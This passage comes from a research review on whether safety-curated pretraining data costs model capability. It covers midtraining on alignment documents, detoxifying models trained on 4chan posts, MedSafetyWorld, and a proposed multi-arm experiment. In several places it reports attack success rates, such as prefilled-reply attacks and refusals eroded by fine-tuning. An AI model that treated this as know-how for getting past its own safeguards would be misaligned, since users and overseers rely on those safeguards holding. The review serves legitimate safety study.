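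The team doesn't discuss whether the models got worse at giving answers in the expected form. They chose a sampling temperature for these tests, which suggests that the models had to write out their answers. A model could then know the right answer but be marked wrong for presenting it badly. Since the team has released the models, anyone could check this without further training by comparing the probabilities each model assigns to the possible answers. If the PIQA gap disappeared, most of the apparent loss in common sense would be a loss of skill at presenting answers.

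### Later work on alignment midtraining

Later researchers have mostly added such documents to finished base models, which avoids the cost of pretraining. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 110 billion parameters, using an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign trading runs to ships' crews. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers that follow a fairness charter and others on documents about dispatchers that pick the cheapest crew. They trained a control model on the same amount of unrelated text.

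The capability tests used the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, after 190 million tokens of midtraining. MMLU scores stayed "largely unchanged" compared with the model without midtraining, and IFEval scores fell slightly with both the charter documents and the profit documents. On this evidence, the alignment tax is about zero for knowledge and slightly positive for following instructions. As in the Geodesic experiment, the values described in the documents seem to have little effect on how much capability is lost.

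Baines and colleagues mixed their documents with an equal amount of ordinary midtraining text, a common way to stop a model from forgetting what it knows. That may have protected the MMLU score, but the Geodesic team used the same proportions in their final stage and still measured a 6-point loss. Model size could easily explain the difference, since GLM-4.5-Air is about sixteen times larger. It also had fewer tokens of midtraining. Most of the results in both papers come from a single seed, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

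The invented world is useful for studying motives, but it can't establish a negative tax. The midtrained models complied with harmful requests about as often as before and refused harmless ones somewhat more often. The motive was also fragile. After fine-tuning on 8,192 examples consistent with both following the charter and seeking profit, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter in 90 percent of test cases where the two conflicted, compared with 37 percent for the control. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the charter model's rate fell to 13 percent.

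They also cite work at OpenAI in which the effects of alignment midtraining tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. If later training removes the good conduct but doesn't restore the lost capability, the alignment tax remains without the safety benefit. A fair measurement would therefore take both the safety score and the benchmark score from the finished model, as the Geodesic team did.

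Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, come closest to reporting a gain in capability. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,700 synthetic documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. On their own 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, models trained on documents scored 77 percent, compared with 40 percent for models trained on question-and-answer pairs. But the document-trained models had seen far more text about compassion, and their advantage disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

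Brazilek and Tidmarsh measured capabilities only with HellaSwag. The score rose from 77 to 79 percent, which gives a T of −2 points, but each score has a margin of error of 4.2 points. The margin for the difference is about 6 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. The reported p-value of 0.733 also suggests that the unrounded gain was nearer 1 point than 2. They sensibly conclude only that they found no difference, but in their summary they report "no degradation" in capabilities, and one benchmark is weak support for that broader claim.

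They ran HellaSwag on instruction-tuned models because the base model scored 0 on every capability benchmark they tried. Guessing among HellaSwag's four options would score 25 percent, so the zero almost certainly means that the scoring couldn't recognise the base model's answers. Conventional safety scores barely moved either, with changes in power-seeking, willingness to accept correction and resistance to harmful requests all too small to distinguish from chance. The documents made the model more compassionate, at least until further training, but there is no sign that they made it safer in the usual sense.

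Brazilek and Tidmarsh also trained a model on documents about urban density, produced by the same method as those about animals. This model would have made a good control for capability, but they compared it with the animal model only on tests of compassion. Running HellaSwag and a few harder benchmarks on both models would show whether text about compassion affects capability differently from other synthetic text.

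## Checking that the curated model is in fact safer

Most experiments so far have measured capability more carefully than safety. A higher benchmark score without a safety gain shows only that the training text was better, as with the quality filters that Longpre and colleagues tested.

The safety result can also change between training stages. A base model's behaviour mostly reflects its corpus. Post-training can then hide the differences between models until further fine-tuning brings them back, as happened with the model that Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest pages.

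Which stage matters most depends on how people will use the model. A company that offers its model only through its own website should care most about the post-trained version. A developer who publishes the weights also has to consider that anyone can fine-tune the model later.

### Toxic text can make toxicity easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model trained on more toxic text is easier to detoxify afterwards. In their account, a concept such as toxicity often seems to correspond to a direction in the space of a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Models represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Suppressing one concept therefore also disturbs the concepts that overlap with it.

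The team defines the entanglement of a concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i

Here v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. E(i) is 0 if v(i) is at right angles to all the other directions, and 1 if it equals another direction or its opposite.

They first tried this on a toy model with a four-dimensional activation space. It learned sequences from three artificial sources, with four distinct sequences per source, so it had to fit twelve features into four dimensions. In any such arrangement, at least one pair of features must overlap by at least √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43. The team gave one source less data than the others, varied the amount, and trained ten models at each setting. When that source was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement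 fell towards the other features' average of around 0.8.

By analogy, a model that has rarely seen toxic text might represent toxicity along directions it also uses for unrelated concepts. To test this on real text, the team trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, raised the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 percentage points, and used two random seeds for each mixture.

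They then trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic sentences from the activations of each attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of a text. The classifiers were more accurate on the model trained with 25 percent 4chan posts than on the one trained only on C4. The average difference was small, between 0.67 and 1.18 points, but the 4chan model had more heads with high accuracy. Those heads matter because the team's main detoxification method, steering, adjusts only the 30 heads with the most accurate classifiers. It shifts their activations away from the toxic direction at each step of text generation.

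The table compares the C4-only model with the one that gave the best results after steering, whose training data was 10 percent 4chan posts. The toxicity scores come from the Perspective API and range from 0 to 100. The prompts come from ToxiGen, which covers statements about 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts, which contains sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic text. DPO is a common form of post-training that teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers.

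| Model and treatment | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 only, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
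| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic than the C4-only model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4-only model with medium steering, and it also predicted ordinary text better. On this evidence, leaving out the 4chan posts makes the base model safer but leaves it more toxic after steering.

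At higher steering strengths, the 4chan model's advantage depends on the test. With medium steering its loss was 2.85, close to the C4-only model's 2.88 with strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. The team trained the activation classifiers on ToxiGen sentences, and if the steering directions came from those classifiers, they would naturally work best on that test. Strong steering also reduces capability substantially. It raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, which multiplies its perplexity by about 1.8.

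The DPO result is more relevant to most developers, who already use similar methods. DPO barely changed the C4-only model, but it cut the 4chan model's toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts from 46.1 to 13.0, and the two models had almost the same loss after DPO. The 4chan posts helped much less with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on example answers, after which the 4chan model's toxicity was only about 2 points lower than the C4-only model's on either set of prompts.

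Removing the 4chan posts did not improve capability either. The average over eight benchmarks was 51 or 52 percent for every mixture. Since the models with more 4chan posts had also seen more text in total, the team compared MMLU scores at equal numbers of training tokens. The C4-only model scored 31.2 percent, compared with 32.1 percent for the model with 10 percent 4chan posts and 32.8 percent for the one with 20 percent. With the 10 percent mixture as the comparison model, filtering has a T of +0.9 on MMLU, which could easily be noise for models this close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

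Li and colleagues also tried an automated attack on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, both models complied with at least 80 percent of the requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 percent of requests against the C4-only model and 38.5 percent against the 4chan model. The margin of error for that 7.5-point difference is about 10 points, so the attack results add little evidence that the 4chan model is safer.

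This result may not generalise to the mixture of fiction, news and insults that a web filter removes, because the 4chan posts have a distinctive style that may make them easier to separate inside a model. The benefit after steering shrank when the posts' share of the training data rose above 10 percent, and the best share might differ for a larger model. As with SafeBeam, anyone with the model's weights can also switch off steering, which here leaves the more toxic model.

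*IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which tokens in the training data contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. This reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with uncensored models. But the method changes the training objective, so its success doesn't show that deleting toxic pages would work as well.

### Models can learn harmful abilities from safe text

A filter may also fail because the text it leaves in is enough to teach a model what the filter was meant to remove. *Beyond Safe Data* demonstrates this in MedSafetyWorld, an invented medical world with 10,000 compounds and 1,500 health outcomes, some of them unsafe. The paper treats a statement that a compound causes heart failure as legitimate, since a patient might need to know. It counts only the reverse as harmful, which is naming a compound when someone asks for one that causes heart failure.

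The team trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such statements. One model was pretrained without any harmful statements. After post-training, it and all the other models refused direct harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers in 30.6 percent of cases when an attacker supplied the start of its reply. That rate rose to 43.2 percent after fine-tuning on harmless questions. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings gave higher rates, 43.0 percent before fine-tuning and 62.0 percent after.

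The model had learned the dangerous effects of compounds from legitimate statements. It had also learned, from statements about safe outcomes, to work backwards from an outcome to a compound. Combining the two is enough to answer a harmful request.

Removing every statement about an unsafe outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. Much of this loss is due to the test's design, because some of the legitimate questions were about dangerous effects, which the model could no longer learn about in pretraining. If those questions made up a third of the test and the model got all of them wrong, its score would fall to about 49 percent. The loss would still matter to a patient asking whether two drugs are safe together.

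The team instead added short safety judgments to the text. In the invented world, this lowered the two rates to 7.6 and 2.2 percent, with 75.0 percent accuracy on legitimate questions. They also tried it on real text, training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one safe or unsafe. After an unsafe passage, they added the type of harm and a marker that ends the text. The post-training examples contained the same kind of judgments, so the finished model labels its own answer as it generates it and stops if the answer becomes unsafe.

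The next table shows why the stage of measurement matters. Its two columns come from different tests, so figures can be compared only within a column. In the base-model test, the model continues harmful openings, while in the other test an attacker supplies the start of the model's reply.

| Where the team added judgments | Attack success, base model | Attack success, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
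| Nowhere | 9.9% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 2.9% | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 9.9% | 17.7% |
| Both | 2.9% | 7.5% |

Adding judgments only in pretraining made the base model much safer, but ordinary post-training erased the benefit. A team that tested only the base model would have reported a safety gain that was missing from the post-trained model. Most of the final improvement came from post-training, though the pretraining judgments cut the remaining rate of unsafe behavior by more than half.

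The model with judgments at both stages averaged 46.8 percent on six benchmarks, against 47.6 for the ordinary model, a T of +0.8. In a variant, a 20-billion-parameter language model also wrote a hint of about 15 words before each new passage, describing what would come next. This variant averaged 48.8 percent, for a T of about −1.3, and its attack success rate after post-training was 0.3 percent. Its alignment tax is nominally negative, and larger in magnitude than the one from Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages.

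The team claims only that the curated model's capability is comparable to the ordinary model's, and that caution seems right. Judgments without hints lowered the average, so the gain probably comes from the hints, which are summaries by a much larger model and have little to do with safety. Training a model with hints but no judgments would show whether the judgments contribute anything. The scores also contain some noise, since the paper lists 51.7 percent in one table and 51.9 percent in another for the same public model.

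The safety gain was also fragile under fine-tuning. The model without hints kept an attack success rate of 0 percent after training on arithmetic problems when the developer controlled fine-tuning and mixed in examples with judgments. When users could fine-tune and run it as they liked, the rate rose to 20.8 percent after harmless training and 79.5 percent after training on harmful examples. The variant with hints had the better benchmark average but was less robust, reaching 33.5 percent after harmless training without judgments.

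*Beyond Safe Data* also independently tests the public model from Maini and colleagues. When an attacker supplied the start of the reply, that model complied with 60.9 percent of harmful requests, only slightly less than the ordinary model's 64.2 percent. It scored 13.1 percent on IFEval, compared with 27.4 percent for the ordinary model, which the paper attributes to refusals of harmless requests. For example, it refused to help with an advertisement for diapers. The two models differ in post-training and in the amount of pretraining text, so the safety data may not be the cause. But none of the nine benchmarks that Maini and colleagues used would have detected this kind of loss.

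### Safety from quality curation alone

Other researchers have reported that models become safer when developers select text for quality, without a harm filter. An early example is Microsoft's phi-1.5, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained almost entirely on textbook-style material written by language models (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023, *Textbooks Are All You Need II*). The rest of its training data was 6 billion tokens of filtered code.

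Phi-1.5's developers wrote 86 prompts to elicit toxic or biased text and graded the models' answers by hand. Phi-1.5 failed on 34, compared with 54 for Llama 2 7B and 50 for Falcon-7B. The larger models also misunderstood more prompts, but this doesn't explain the gap, because among the prompts each model understood, phi-1.5 failed on 42 percent and the others on more than 70 percent.

One prompt was about the first action of an AI that had just become self-aware. Falcon-7B wrote about killing people, while phi-1.5 wrote about trying to understand the people who had given it instructions. The contrast fits the later idea behind *Alignment Pretraining* that models learn expectations about AI from their training text.

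But this is weak evidence about quality filtering, because the three models come from different developers and differ in size, training text and much else. The textbooks may also be inoffensive because the language models that wrote them had already had safety training. Li, Bubeck and colleagues trained a better comparison model, phi-1.5-web-only, on filtered web pages and code. It scored 30.9 percent on MMLU and phi-1.5 scored 37.6 percent, which gives a T of −6.7. But they don't report hand-graded safety results for the web-only model, so the comparison can't establish a negative alignment tax.

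In a more controlled experiment, described in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four already post-trained models on posts from Twitter (now X). Each model trained on 1.22 million tokens of either junk or control posts, then went through the same short round of instruction tuning.

They defined junk in two ways, by engagement and by quality. For the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. For the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini separated sensational or superficial posts from thoughtful ones. The table shows risk scores out of 100, based on GPT-4o's ratings of how harmful the answers to AdvBench's harmful requests were. Higher scores are worse.

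| Model | No posts | Engagement: control | Engagement: junk | Quality: control | Quality: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 74.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 33.8 | 26.2 |

Short, popular posts raised the risk score by an average of 11.6 points relative to their control posts. Posts that GPT-4o-mini classed as junk raised it by only 1 point on average, and made one of the four models safer. On a second set of harmful requests, these posts raised the score by 3.5 points. The GPT-4o-mini definition, which is closer to an ordinary quality filter, therefore had the weaker effect on safety.

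Junk posts also hurt reasoning. Llama 3 8B scored 57.2 percent on ARC-Challenge with step-by-step reasoning after training on short, popular posts, compared with 72.1 percent after training on the control posts. If avoiding junk counts as safety curation, T is −14.9 and the safety gain is large. But the model trained on no posts scored 77.2 percent and was also safer than the control, so a developer would do better to leave out both kinds of post. When junk was defined by quality instead, using control posts rather than junk raised the reasoning score from 67.7 to 76.6 percent but barely changed the AdvBench risk.

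Post length explains much of the safety effect. When Xing and colleagues separated posts by length alone, Llama 3 8B had a risk score of 89.8 with short posts and 61.2 with long ones. When they separated posts by popularity alone, the scores were 71.2 and 64.8. Toxic content is a less likely cause. The low-quality posts had little effect on AdvBench risk even though they were about three times as toxic as their controls, whereas the short, popular posts were less than twice as toxic as theirs.

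The comparison controls for the number of tokens, the training method and the platform. Its main limitation is that the models had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so the experiment measures how easily they stop refusing. Even the high-quality posts raised Llama 3 8B's risk score from 61.4 to 83.8. A mixture with 20 percent junk (short, popular posts) left the model's safety and reasoning almost the same as the control posts alone did. A developer who filters a corpus before pretraining therefore can't expect improvements as large as these extreme comparisons suggest.

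### Toxic language and dangerous knowledge

The studies conflict less when models are compared at the same stage of training. For both phi-1.5 and the Olmo models before detoxification, the base model trained on less offensive text produced less offensive output. The conflict arises after detoxification, which phi-1.5 never underwent. The Olmo experiment used small models and an artificial data mixture, but it is more relevant to a developer who will post-train the model anyway. It is evidence against assuming that a safer base model will become a safer assistant.

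The kind of harm probably matters more than the amount of text removed. A model has to recognise insults to avoid them, and it's hard to see how it could learn to without examples. But a model that has learned how to make a weapon can reveal that knowledge whenever its refusals fail, so the case for keeping toxic posts in the corpus doesn't extend to weapons manuals. *Alignment Pretraining* makes a similar distinction for text about AI. It cites the Olmo experiment in support of exposing models to bad examples, but says developers may still need to filter out especially harmful examples of AI behaviour.

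In MedSafetyWorld, filtering out dangerous knowledge worked only when the filter also removed legitimate facts from which the model could infer the harmful ones. A narrower filter may keep the benchmark score intact because it leaves those facts in place, so the safety test should include questions that the model can answer only by combining them.

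## Separating the effect of safety from the effect of better data

A model can be safer and score higher than its comparison model even if the safety work didn't raise the score. Curating a corpus for safety changes several things, some of which would raise scores regardless of the curation's purpose. In *Beyond Safe Data*, for example, the benchmark average rose only when the safety judgments were accompanied by hints from a larger model.

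### Five other reasons for a higher score

The harm filter may remove low-quality text by mistake. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) applied the harm classifier from *Safety Pretraining* to the web corpus behind Olmo 3. A stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then regraded a sample of the flagged pages. Of 975 pages to which the classifier had given the worst grade, Claude confirmed only 2.7 percent as severely harmful and rated 61 percent as harmless. Typical false alarms were search-engine spam, domain registration records, piracy keywords, chemical safety sheets and source code. Discarding spam may well raise benchmark scores for reasons unrelated to harm.

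Rewriting harmful pages also replaces menus, broken sentences and advertisements with fluent synthetic text, from which a model may learn more.

The rewriting model may also add its own knowledge to the data. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, had a small model turn web pages into questions and answers. Only 34.8 percent of the results were faithful to the page. In 57.0 percent, the answer was wrong or had no support in the page, so it came from the model. Safety rewriting encourages such additions, because the rewriter has to explain why something is harmful even if the page doesn't.

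Another possible cause is format, since refusals are dialogues in which a question gets a direct reply, much as in a benchmark. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, estimates in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that conversations make up less than 2.7 percent of web text. A modest amount of synthetic dialogue can therefore greatly increase how often a model sees a question followed by an answer.

Finally, curation changes how often text repeats. In one *BeyondWeb* experiment, a one-billion-parameter model scored 46.2 percent after training on 20 billion distinct tokens and 45.5 percent after training on 10 billion tokens twice. A filter that shrinks the corpus can cause a similar loss, and rewritten pages can reverse it just by adding more text.

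### An experiment with five arms

A laboratory could separate most of these effects by training five models (arms A to E) on the same token budget. If a filtered corpus is too small to fill the budget, the laboratory repeats its pages. Arms D and E use the same rewriting model and the same number of rewritten tokens. The scores below are invented.

| Arm | Training corpus | Benchmark score | Attack success rate |
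|---|---|---|---|
| A | Raw corpus | 45.0 | 40% |
| B | A random tenth removed | 44.8 | 40% |
| C | The harmful tenth removed | 45.2 | 43% |
| D | As C, plus neutral rewrites of the removed pages | 46.4 | 38% |
| E | As C, plus safety-framed rewrites of the removed pages | 46.3 | 30% |

Using each letter for that arm's benchmark score, the total gain splits into four parts:

E − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C) + (E − D)

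1.3 = −0.2 + 0.4 + 1.2 − 0.1

B − A is the effect of having a smaller amount of distinct text. C − B is the effect of removing harmful pages instead of random ones. D − C is the effect of adding rewritten text, including its style, its format and any knowledge the rewriter adds. E − D is the effect of the safety framing.

The laboratory could accurately report a tax of −1.3 and a 10-point fall in the attack success rate. But nearly all of the benchmark gain came from rewriting, and the safety framing slightly lowered the benchmark score. A competitor who cared only about benchmarks would train arm D. Compared with that model, arm E has a tax of +0.1 and an attack success rate 8 points lower. That trade is well worth making for the developer, but the tax is low, not negative.

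The difference between C and B still combines the effect of removing harmful pages with the effect of removing poorly written ones. To separate them, the laboratory needs a sixth arm, F, which removes a harmless page for each harmful page that C removes, matched on quality score and preferably on length and subject. If F scored 45.3, removing these harmless pages would have raised the score by 0.5 points compared with random removal, slightly more than the 0.4 points from removing harmful ones. The harm filter would then have helped only because the pages it removed were poorly written. If F instead scored 44.8, the same as B, the gain in C would have to come from something the quality score doesn't measure, possibly the harm itself.

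The match is only as accurate as the quality score. Some quality classifiers, such as NVIDIA's, were trained on labels that count toxic text as low quality by definition. A harmless page with the same low score as a well-written abusive page is likely to be worse written, so removing it would help more. The comparison would then make removing harmful pages look less useful than it is. Matching on two unrelated quality scores would reduce the problem.

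Arm D is also hard to build. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* that a Llama model refused to rewrite unsafe text until they fine-tuned it for the task. A model that does rewrite the text may still add disclaimers, which would make D more like E and hide part of the effect of the safety framing. The laboratory should therefore check samples of the neutral rewrites for warnings and moral comments.

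A faithful neutral rewrite of a harmful page may remain harmful. In that case, the safety difference between arms D and E reflects both the removal of dangerous content and the explanation that replaces it. Another arm could delete the dangerous sentences without comment, though this would make the rewrites shorter.

A well-funded academic group could afford the computing. Minder and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 790 processor-hours. Six arms with four seeds each would take about 19,000 processor-hours, roughly three times what the team needed to train one 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. If scores have a standard deviation of half a point across seeds, each difference between arms would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The experiment could then detect the hypothetical 1.2-point effect of rewriting, but not the smaller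 effects of filtering or safety framing.

### Where the published experiments fit

Most experiments with harm filters have only arms A and C, so the difference between them, C − A, combines the effect of removing harm with the effect of losing distinct text. Li and colleagues add that removing toxic text makes the corpus less diverse, which can happen even when plenty of text remains. Longpre and colleagues used filters that removed the best pages or the least toxic ones. These filters show whether the direction of filtering matters, but they can't replace random removal.

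Maini and colleagues have versions of arms A, C and E. Without arm D, the 0.8-point difference between their C and E cannot be divided into an effect of rewriting and an effect of safety. Sam and colleagues trained models that correspond to C and E, so they also lack arm D.

Tan and colleagues tried rewriting text for both quality and safety, but their experiments don't separate the two effects. They split each document into chunks of 128 tokens and had a strong model rewrite the next chunk, so the model in training learned to continue unsafe text safely. They report a relative safety gain of 18.5 percent over ordinary continued pretraining. But in the safety experiments, the model that judged the continuations rewarded safety and quality together. The quality and safety experiments also used different text, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the safety framing either.

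No published study appears to have run all five arms. Minder and colleagues came closest to testing D against E. They inserted short comments into about a tenth of their training documents, in which a language model reflects in the first person on the preceding text, guided by a written list of values they call a constitution. For one of the smaller models, they replaced these reflections with summaries. Both corpora kept the original documents, including the harmful ones, so the comparison isolates the framing of the added text but doesn't test it on data with the harmful documents removed.

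The model trained with summaries did about as well as the ordinary model on a test of choosing actions that fit the constitution, while the model trained with reflections did better. So the improvement in values came from what the comments were about, not just from more synthetic text. But the summaries also made the model slightly harder to trick into harmful answers, so some of the safety gain in other studies may come from rewriting in general. Researchers therefore need arm D to interpret attack success rates as well as benchmark scores.

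The effects also don't add up. When the team kept the reflections but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents, the model's score on the constitution test fell almost to the ordinary model's. That version is closer to arm E, which adds safety text after removing harmful pages. The same safety text can apparently be much less useful on a filtered corpus, so E − D needs testing both with and without the filter.

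Minder and colleagues claim only that the reflections generally preserved capability. The larger models that saw the reflections at the end of pretraining lost a little capability. They suggest that this happened either by chance or because learning the desired values left less capacity for facts.

In the team's tests, the public model from Maini and colleagues refused 33.2 percent of harmless requests. When the team applied its own post-training to the same base model, the rate fell to 17.3 percent. Most of the excess refusals therefore came from post-training rather than from the safety data in pretraining, although the new version also complied with more harmful requests.

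*Alignment Pretraining* provides the best available evidence on how safety framing affects capability, because its difference between aligned and misaligned documents resembles E − D. Models trained on aligned documents averaged 0.7 to 1.5 points lower than those trained on misaligned ones. Misaligned documents aren't neutral, but these results do not support claim (c), that safety content itself makes a model more capable.

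### What rephrasing does without a safety aim

No safety study has measured D − C, so the best estimate comes from researchers who rewrote pages only to raise capability. The technique became popular after *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) introduced WRAP, a method in which a fairly small language model rewrites web pages into better-organised formats and the new model trains on both the originals and the rewrites. According to *BeyondWeb*, WRAP made pretraining more than three times as fast, and question-and-answer text worked best. Maini later led *Safety Pretraining*, which cites WRAP as the basis for its own rewriting.

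The table compares gains from ordinary rewriting with the gain from safety rewriting.

| Source and treatment | Model size | Score without rewrites | Score with rewrites | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BeyondWeb*, WRAP method | 8 billion | 56.6 | 58.4 | 1.8 |
| *BeyondWeb*, its own method | 8 billion | 56.6 | 63.7 | 7.1 |
| *BeyondWeb*, high-quality pages rewritten | 1 billion | 45.5 | 49.2 | 3.7 |
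| *BeyondWeb*, low-quality pages rewritten | 1 billion | 45.6 | 48.6 | 3.0 |
| Yu and Xiong | 1.1 billion | 51.7 | 55.8 | 4.1 |
| Yu and Xiong | 2 billion | 54.5 | 58.6 | 4.1 |
| Maini and colleagues, safety rewrites | 1.7 billion | 42.7 | 43.5 | 0.8 |

Each team used its own benchmarks and amounts of synthetic text, so the gains are only roughly comparable. The 7.1-point gain is partly due to better source pages, because the comparison model trained on RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus, while DatologyAI applied its own method to selected pages from a better corpus. DatologyAI also sells this kind of curation, which is another reason to treat its result with caution.

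The experiments with the 1-billion-parameter model are better controlled. In the first, the training data for both models came from the same 10 billion tokens of good web pages. One model was trained on the original pages twice, and the other was trained on the originals once and rewritten versions once. The rewritten versions raised the score by 3.7 points.

The experiment with low-quality pages is closer to safety rewriting. One model trained on equal amounts of good and poor pages, and the other on the same good pages plus rewritten versions of the poor ones. Rewriting half of the training text raised the score by 3.0 points. If the gain were proportional, rewriting a tenth of a corpus would add 0.6 points. The safety-rewriting model from Maini and colleagues beat their raw-data model by a similar amount, 0.7 points. The proportional estimate is rough, but ordinary rewriting could account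 for their whole gain.

Their corpus was already largely educational, which may have left less to gain. In *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024), Stability AI's language team replicated earlier rephrasing results on C4 and found that gains shrink as the source text gets better. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares rewriting web text in a clear, Wikipedia-like style to "an aggressive data filtering or quality enhancement step". Safety rewriting in a similar style would probably bring some of the same benefit.

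### Which feature of the rewrites helps

Knowledge from a stronger model seems unlikely to explain most of these gains. DatologyAI had an 8-billion-parameter model write continuations of web pages, which let it add many facts of its own, but the score rose only from 45.5 to 46.2. Plain summaries, which should add fewer new facts, raised it to 46.7. The company's own method reached 50.4, so much of the benefit seems to depend on how the rewriter presents the material.

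Yu and Xiong tested faithfulness more directly. They trained the rewriter with a reward for staying close to the source, which raised the share of faithful question-and-answer text from 34.8 to 96.1 percent. The smallest model they pretrained scored 50.3 percent when the rewriter had this reward and 48.5 percent when it did not, so more freedom to add outside content made the training text less useful. Their main results somewhat favor rewriting, because they trained each model until it stopped improving, and the models with rewritten text trained for longer.

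A model can even benefit from training on its own rewrites, without a stronger teacher. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model turned 1.3 million tokens of articles into 840 million tokens of rephrased text. Training on that text improved its performance on questions about the articles by 16.6 percent. The rewriter needs some skill, since a Llama model with a billion parameters produced nothing useful in that experiment, but beyond a certain size, larger rewriters gave no further benefit.

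The format of the rewritten text explains part of the gain, and different formats appear to help with different tests. With WRAP's question-and-answer text, the score of DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model rose from 47.7 to 54.5 percent on a reading-comprehension exam and from 66.1 to 70.5 percent on yes-or-no questions about a passage, but fell slightly on HellaSwag and PIQA. When Yu and Xiong left out question-and-answer text and similar formats, the score on a science quiz dropped from 85.4 to 80.7 percent. When they left out ordinary paraphrases instead, the HellaSwag score dropped from 38.7 to 35.2 percent.

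Safety data also changes the format of the corpus, because it adds refusals and dialogues. A gain confined to short-answer questions would suggest that format is the cause. The neutral rewrites in arm D should therefore use the same mixture of dialogues, lessons and articles as the safety-framed ones. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) shows how to run such comparisons by varying the prompt, the rewriting model and the source pages separately. Adding a safety-framed prompt and a matching neutral one to its framework would supply the missing arms.

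### Does poor text explain the effects of harm filtering?

Rewriting studies can help estimate D − C, but they don't explain why removing harmful pages helps in some experiments and hurts in others. Claim (b) attributes any gain to the removal of poor text. Suppose each page has an average value as training text. If a filter removes a share r of the corpus, the average value of the remaining text changes by

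gain = r × (K − M)

where K is the average value of the pages the filter keeps and M is the average value of those it removes. Filtering helps if the removed pages are worse than the rest and hurts if they are better. The formula ignores the cost of having less distinct text, which arm B measures.

Results from three kinds of corpus fit this account fairly well. Harm filtering raised scores on Dolma's lightly processed web crawl, where adult and forum pages probably put M below K. It lowered scores on C4, where M may well have been above K, since Longpre and colleagues found higher quality scores for toxic documents. On the largely educational corpus from Maini and colleagues, keeping only the safest pages changed the average score by 0.1 points, perhaps because the removed and remaining pages were about equally useful.

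Harm filtering had worse results on C4 than on the educational corpus, even though the educational corpus is at least as clean. This rules out a simpler version of the explanation, in which filtering does more damage the cleaner the starting corpus is. The quality of the removed pages relative to the rest seems to matter more than the quality of the whole corpus.

But this explanation came after the results, and only C4 has published measurements of both toxicity and quality on the text used in the filtering experiment. For the other two corpora, the relation between K and M is a guess based on similar text. The experiments also differ in their classifiers, benchmarks and much else, and three kinds of corpus are too few to rule out that one of those differences changed the sign of the effect. The quality score also may not reflect how useful a page is for training.

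Leaving out the 4chan posts that Li and colleagues added to C4 improved neither the benchmark average nor the MMLU score at equal numbers of training tokens. This is unexpected, because most quality filters would presumably reject those posts. Either the posts were more useful than they look, or these benchmarks are too insensitive to detect the difference.

The relation between K and M also depends on the filter. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out that word lists can remove inoffensive discussions of offensive terms, which a more accurate classifier might keep.

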